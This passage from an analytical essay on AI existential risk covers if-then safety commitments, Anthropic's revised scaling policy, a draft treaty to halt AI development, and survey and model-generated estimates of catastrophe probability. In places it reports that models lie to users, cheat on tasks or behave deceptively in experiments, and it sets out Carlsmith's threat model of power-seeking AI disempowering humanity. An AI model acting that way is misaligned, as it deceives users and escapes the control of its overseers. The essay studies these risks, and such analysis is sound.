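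Bengio's argument is also a partial reply to LeCun's comparison with regulating jets in 1925. A legislature can set out principles and let a regulator adapt them as the technology changes, as American law does for the Federal Aviation Administration, so it doesn't have to write the rule about turbine blades itself. Bengio would also fund far more safety research and have governments negotiate treaties, which goes well beyond cheap preparation.

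The case for precaution is stronger on whether to act than on how much to do. Halting AI has dangers of its own, including deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented, so someone could also demand very strong evidence that a halt is safe. Bengio accepts that policymakers have to weigh both sides. He thinks a somewhat later cure for cancer is worth accepting for a lower risk of losing everything, which is plausible if the delay is short and the risk is as large as he fears.

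The obvious objection to preparation is that it is too vague to help. Hanson's example of people in the year 1000 trying to prevent nuclear war supports this objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support it when they admit that their list of challenges leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of them. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main problems.

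They reply that uncertainty is a reason to choose preparations that help in many futures, such as better forecasting, better advice for officials and more expertise in government. This works for the specific items, because anyone can check whether a civil servant is allowed to use a model or whether governments have agreed on a trigger. It works much less well for their advice to give more power to "competent and responsible decision-makers", because the people who most need to follow it will usually think they already have. Vagueness is therefore a good objection to only part of the programme and doesn't justify delaying the rest.

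### Commit now to act later

A government or company can be much more specific by deciding in advance what would make it act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, gives its general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are.

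His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that does catastrophic damage. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting this advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

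The hard part is finding out whether a model has the capability. Ideally, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead set similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen. To learn which steps people most need help with, they could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI and answer the novices' questions over a messaging app. The easiest method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If it does badly, it is probably far from the capability, but researchers learn little if it does well, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon.

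Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about timing can all accept them. Someone who expects the capability next year expects safeguards then too, while a person who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay only for some tests. Karnofsky would also leave a margin by starting safeguards when tests show the capability is near.

Companies took up the idea quickly. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in April 2025, the company would not release a model with a "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the higher level, "Critical", it required safeguards even during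 development. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

At least one of these commitments changed what a company did. Anthropic (2026) reviews the first two and a half years of its policy and reports that the policy led it to develop better filters for requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company turned on these and other stricter safeguards in May 2025 and found the burden reasonable.

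The main objection is that companies can change the triggers, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 dropped that language, and with it the implied promise to pause. The old policy also required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and at that point Anthropic only recommends that the whole industry provide such an explanation.

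Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards are more than any company can provide alone. The research organisation RAND has judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

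Critics had expected something like this. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of the change, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. A retort there was that a promise to pause isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky's defenders could point out that his 2024 paper had suggested "escape clauses", letting a developer stop complying if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's old policy had such a clause in a footnote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk didn't rise.

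Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences for the company would have been severe. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, including some it uses only internally. These are real gains, but they mostly give outsiders more information, and Anthropic still writes most of the reports without independent review. It kept its commitment when the safeguards were manageable, but not when they might have required it to stop, which was the part that mattered most for existential risk.

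People can also move a trigger without rewriting any document. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that someone in 2020 might have committed to a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and development has continued. A defender could say that the trigger would have been badly chosen, because researchers have learned that a model can deceive people in an experiment without being able to do much harm. That may well be right, but people could say the same each time a model meets a trigger and nothing terrible happens, and so continue past one that marks a real danger.

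The best reply is to give someone other than the company control of the trigger. Karnofsky always hoped that voluntary commitments would become a basis for regulation. A law would also bind a company's rivals, which removes its main excuse for weakening its own rules. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend this to countries, which would promise to act if AI reached agreed danger levels and would check on one another. One response to the proposal was that countries would race to the point of danger in the hope of being able to stop there. A treaty also wouldn't resolve the ambiguity that Anthropic describes, and two rival governments would probably find it harder than one company to agree that a model had crossed a threshold.

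### Halt now

Critics of if-then commitments often conclude that governments should have limited AI development directly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, preparation that lets development continue isn't nearly enough, and a trigger is useful only if it stops everyone before anyone builds a superintelligence.

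Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky and Soares, summarise the reasoning. An AI's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the system will do in a new situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers still can't fully stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

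A person can support a halt without accepting all of this. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, takes no position on how likely extinction is and doesn't specify how the prohibition it calls for would work. Scher and colleagues provide those details in a draft international agreement published the following month. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement.

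The agreement would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the coalition may grant for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations.
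- For models that already exist, the limit on further training is 10²³.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the maximum. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what systems can do than how much computation their training uses, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

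Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities where inspectors could check compliance. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one. That would make it hard to break the ban with a small hidden cluster.

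Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10²² operations could then achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, including the algorithmic progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse think might be worth speeding up. Inspectors would interview researchers and work inside high-risk organisations, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last.

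They also explain why governments shouldn't plan to halt later. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others. By then, chips will be more widespread, and some governments may have built secret data centres.

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and countries have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence. They think this could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

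Many people think a halt like this is impossible to enforce. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. Those failures didn't make the treaty useless, but a single superintelligence built in secret could defeat the whole purpose of a halt. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, including those in countries that never joined. Such threats might deter a small country, but against the United States or China they would risk nuclear war. The draft also requires both of those countries to consent to an urgent inspection of a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection of its own. Each would then have to rely on its spies, on whistleblowers and on routine inspections of declared sites.

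Supporters of a halt reply that countries would mostly comply out of self-interest. No government gains from building something that kills its own people, so inspections would mainly need to reassure each side that the other understood this. Bengio adds that verification is more feasible than it looks because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, though he warns that a huge drop in the cost of training could undermine verification. China may be more open to an agreement than Americans often assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins.

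This reply depends on leaders believing in the danger. A president who thinks the risk of extinction is 1%, and that the prize is control of the world, may prefer to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and propose building up to one in stages, beginning with transparency. One country can't do much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that eventually broke down could still be worth having if safety research advanced in the meantime, and they think even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

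Ending a halt may be as hard as enforcing one. The evidence for ending it would have to come from systems weak enough to be legal, or from the few exceptions, and success with those might not show that the same methods work on a superintelligence. Experts could then disagree for decades about whether the conditions had been met, and a halt that never ended could itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Scher and colleagues answer that leaders can always shorten a long halt, but can't extend a short one after someone has built a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to fix an early end date. But Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to loosen the limits, so the country that was behind in AI when the halt began could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety.

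## How likely a catastrophe is thought to be

A halt that could last for decades is much easier to justify if the chance of catastrophe is 25% than if it is 1%, and well-informed people give both estimates. Most published estimates come from surveys. Some come from individuals who simply named a number, and a few come from attempts to break the risk into steps and multiply their probabilities.

### A panel of experts in 2026

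The newest survey figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert answered 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

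The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. The slow scenario looks less and less likely because AI agents already do much more than assist in software, although machines have much further to go at physical work.

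Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert put only a tenth of the century's risk before 2030, so this expert doesn't expect mass death as soon as machines overtake people. This offers limited reassurance, because the institute asked about deaths, and people could lose control of AI years before anyone died as a result.

These experts also attribute a large part of the total danger to AI. For the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute divided each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, and the median share was about two thirds for the rapid world and roughly 30% for the slow world. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it will be involved in almost any route to disaster, while others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial.

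Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to impose protective rules.

### People who work on the danger

AI safety leaders give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

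The median respondent also saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

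Some of it came from how people interpreted the word "disempowerment". One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were left. So for some respondents, the 25% covers outcomes they wouldn't call an existential catastrophe.

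Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into the danger that people use AI to take power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. But the organisers asked how to change the present allocation, so a respondent could have considered misaligned AI the greater danger and still thought enough people were working on it.

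The 25% is hard to generalise from because of who was invited. People who think AI poses little danger have little reason to build a career on reducing it, and are unlikely to be invited to such a summit. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their views, given them memos by central figures in the same circle, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many people had probably answered before reading them. People who study a danger and find it large are the ones likely to go on working on it, so selection doesn't show that the attendees are wrong. But their median is the view of one community rather than of experts in general.

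### Superforecasters and AI researchers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older exercise that ran from June to October 2022, put the same question to experts on particular dangers and to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups were closer on catastrophe from any cause, which the experts put at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction from any cause, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%.

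The tournament ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures don't measure current opinion. The experts may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of them had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this problem because they include people whether or not they are interested in the danger. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,321 answered the most general version of the main question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at any time in the future. Their median answer was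 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

The other respondents were asked one of two variants of the general question. Those asked only about the next hundred years also gave a median of 5%. Those asked about catastrophe through human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the general question covers that route and others.

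Every respondent was also asked to imagine that machines could outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity. On average they gave 9% to "extremely bad" results, with human extinction as the example, and 23% to "extremely good" ones. The medians were 5% and 10%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that 68% thought good results more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something like human extinction.

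About 15% of the people contacted took part, so the results could be substantially biased if worried researchers were keener to reply. But Grace explains in *FAQ*, a page about the survey's methods, that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. She reports that among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that respondents who were already worried didn't produce the result, though people who have hardly thought about a question may not be reliable judges of it.

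The survey is now three years old. Grace and her colleagues ran another in 2024 and said the results would come soon, but they don't seem to have published them. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that policy while putting the risk at only a few per cent.

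### Answers from AI models

Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers on November 6, 2026, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' figure. The models' answers also varied far less than people's do, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When the models had to choose a likely cause from a list of four, they chose loss of control 88% of the time.

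This agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people would be. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published survey results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training. It is harder to explain in this way why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. A typical cheap model gave about 7%, and a typical expensive one 13%. The stronger models may reason better about the danger, or they may just have absorbed more of the literature that warns of it. Newer models didn't give higher figures than older ones, and longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate.

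On September 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models a question similar to LEAP's. Their median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the human experts' figures. The models' answers varied more than Kauk's results might suggest, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute takes such forecasts seriously because a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, though accuracy on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

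### What individuals have said

Estimates from individuals get the most attention and are the hardest to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted him correctly but then described his figure as the chance by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

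Dario Amodei's estimate has also been reported inconsistently, in this case with different outcomes. According to Scher and colleagues, he put the odds at 10–25% that things would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction. Civilisation could go catastrophically wrong without everyone dying, so his figure for extinction alone might be much lower.

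Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, according to Axios, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%, though the two figures may not refer to the same event. Yann LeCun also thinks any estimate is a wild guess, and would say only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That gives no upper limit unless one knows how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

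Several other people who have worked at leading AI companies have given figures of 10% or more. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the chance that AI leads to human extinction is at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates of extinction risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

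Others describe the risk in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% or 30%. Reporters also seek out people with alarming things to say, so quotations like these are poor evidence of what most researchers at the same companies believe.

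### An estimate built from steps

Someone who hears that the risk is 10% can't tell which part of the reasoning to dispute. Joseph Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* first appeared in 2021, made that possible by splitting the danger into six steps. His subject is AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and asked about the period up to 2070:

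1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
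6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The chance that all six happen is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Multiplying only the first four of Carlsmith's probabilities gives a 13.5% chance of a disaster costing a trillion dollars, more than twice his estimate for an existential catastrophe. He therefore thought that, if such a disaster happened, people would more likely than not stop the damage before it became permanent.

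Small changes to the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to the total. Someone who is ten percentage points more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first five steps, and agrees with him about the last, gets a total of 12%. Someone ten points more optimistic about the same five steps gets 1.8%, so the first total is almost seven times the second. A change of a given size has the most effect on the steps with the lowest probabilities. Adding ten points to the third step raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%, whereas adding ten points to the second raises it only to 5.8%.

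In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase if he left the other factors unchanged. Even if it were certain that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so, his 2021 figures for the last four steps would give a total of 9.9%. So anyone who uses his chain of steps and ends up above 10% must be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about alignment, or about whether people would recover from the first failures.

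A chain like this can make a danger look too small, because with enough steps, a modest doubt at each makes almost any outcome seem unlikely. People also find it hard to keep the earlier steps in mind. Carlsmith's fifth step assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, so anyone who judges that step by how controllable AI seems today will give it too low a probability. His chain also covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill or seize power.

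It can also make a danger look too large. By the fifth step, a trillion dollars of damage would have given governments and companies a reason to act, and someone who forgets that will underestimate how hard they would fight back. The likelihood of the fifth step therefore depends largely on whether the damage arrives in stages or all at once.

### What uncertainty about the steps does

Carlsmith gave a single number for each step, although he wasn't sure of any of them. Alex Bates, in the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, used the whole range of other people's estimates for each step. A computer picked a value for each step at random from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Most of the products were low, because one small factor is enough to make a product small, but a few were very high. Bates summarised them with a geometric average, which multiplies the results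 together and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing, and got about 1.6%.

A simple example shows why this average is so low. If two steps each have a true probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, and their geometric average is 9%.

The objection is that someone who has to bet on the outcome should use 25%. She doesn't know which of the four cases she is in, each is equally likely, and over many such bets the event would happen a quarter of the time. The ordinary average of each step is 50%, and 50% of 50% is also 25%. In general, when the steps' values are independent of each other, the average of the products equals the product of the averages:

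E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆].

Being unsure about the factors therefore doesn't lower the overall probability, and can raise it, because the factors probably aren't independent. If alignment turns out harder than expected at the third step, recovery at the fifth will probably be harder too. In the simple case, if the two probabilities were always both high or both low, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%, which average 41%.

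This objection seems right to me­thodologists who want a single probability for making decisions, but there are two things to say for Bates.

There is some reason to use a geometric average when combining different people's forecasts, since it gives less weight to a few very high answers. The spread of the results is also informative. If most plausible futures are fairly safe and a few are extremely dangerous, research that could tell them apart would be very valuable, which is a reason to wait if the research could finish in time. But a government that has to decide before it knows which future it is in should still use the ordinary average, and 1.6% is too low for that purpose.

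### Why the figures differ so much

The main estimates, side by side, look like this. For groups, the last column gives the median.

| Who, and when | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
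| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% |
| Tournament experts, June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No time limit | 5% |
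| 2,704 AI researchers, October 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction | If machines outperform people at every task | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | No time limit | 10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
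| Amodei, quoted in 2025 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Carlsmith, 2021, revised 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, then over 10% |
| Bates, 2022 | Same, using other people's factors | Carlsmith's six steps | About 1.6% |

Estimates can differ several-fold depending only on which outcome is being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought a catastrophe from any cause was nine times as likely as extinction. A low threshold for catastrophe makes high estimates more likely. The experts in the University of Queensland study, who counted a million deaths as catastrophic, thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of such a result if nobody acted over the next five years.

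The period an estimate covers matters even more. The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is about seventeen times their figure for 2030. Hubinger's 10% for a single decade is far more alarming than 10% for the century. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the total by 2100 would be about 54%. He has not claimed that it would, and the risk may well be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people.

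The LEAP experts' estimates differ by a factor of five depending on the assumed speed of progress. Assumptions about policy are easier to miss. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing, and the University of Queensland experts cut their list of 18 risks to 5 when they assumed that people would take practical precautions. Most of the other figures already reflect what the respondent expects people to do about the danger. Someone might therefore give a low number because she trusts governments to step in, and it would be a mistake to cite that number as a reason for governments not to act.

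Who answers can matter as much as any of this. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight for the same outcome over the same period. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. Their question was adapted from one that the AI researchers had answered with a mean of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years later, on a question reworded to refer to "unimpeded" AI progress, so the gap isn't purely due to who answered.

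Better definitions would clear up some of the confusion but not most of the disagreement. The 1,321 AI researchers answered an identically worded question in the same month, yet one in twenty gave a probability of 70% or more while others gave zero.

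## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

When AI researchers disagree this widely, either some of them are badly wrong or none of them has much basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the second explanation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't mind people making such forecasts for research or private decisions, but they object to governments using them to justify limits on what others may do.

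### The argument that the numbers have no basis

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count how often similar things have happened. A car insurer does this with past accidents among similar drivers, and its choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political forecasting is harder. When Greece seemed close to leaving the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, so a forecaster could look instead at failed negotiations, countries that had quit international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

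A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computation AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain and guessing how much a brain uses. Even if they guessed right, that would not help them predict whether people could control AGI.

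That leaves personal judgment as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind, and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. The estimates were also far apart. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

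People sometimes trust a forecaster who can't explain her reasoning, because she has usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't justify this trust when she forecasts rare disasters. The experiment uses logarithmic scoring, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

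Suppose F and G forecast two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, her forecast is ten thousand times too high. This costs her almost nothing. If the event doesn't happen, F scores almost exactly 0 and G scores −0.01. On an event with a true probability of 10%, where they follow the same rule, either of them scores −0.11 or −2.30 depending on luck. Write ε for G's minimum of 1%:

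- F and G follow different rules only for events with a probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
- On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε. Averaged over all events, it is of order ε², or about 0.0001.
- Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
- F's advantage shows only if √(0.1/N) is much smaller than ε², which requires N to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 million.

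So each of them would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. Forecasts that are too low can be penalized heavily, since anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure does best to choose a figure near the top of her range.

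The reasoning is correct, but the number is so large mainly because of the set-up. F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck on events unrelated to G's fault. If they forecast the same events, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. It would take even fewer to expose a forecaster who gave 1% to one-in-a-million events. She would expect about three of 300 independent events of that kind to happen, and if her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none did.

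A forecaster who exaggerates rare risks can therefore be detected. But nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster who is excellent at predicting bank failures may be hopeless at predicting extinction. This lack of comparable events is the main difficulty, and the thought experiment adds little to it. The incentive to aim high is also less damaging than it sounds, because the average of a forecaster's range, which logarithmic scoring rewards her for reporting, is the right figure for making a decision, even when it is well above the middle of the range.

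### What follows if nobody knows

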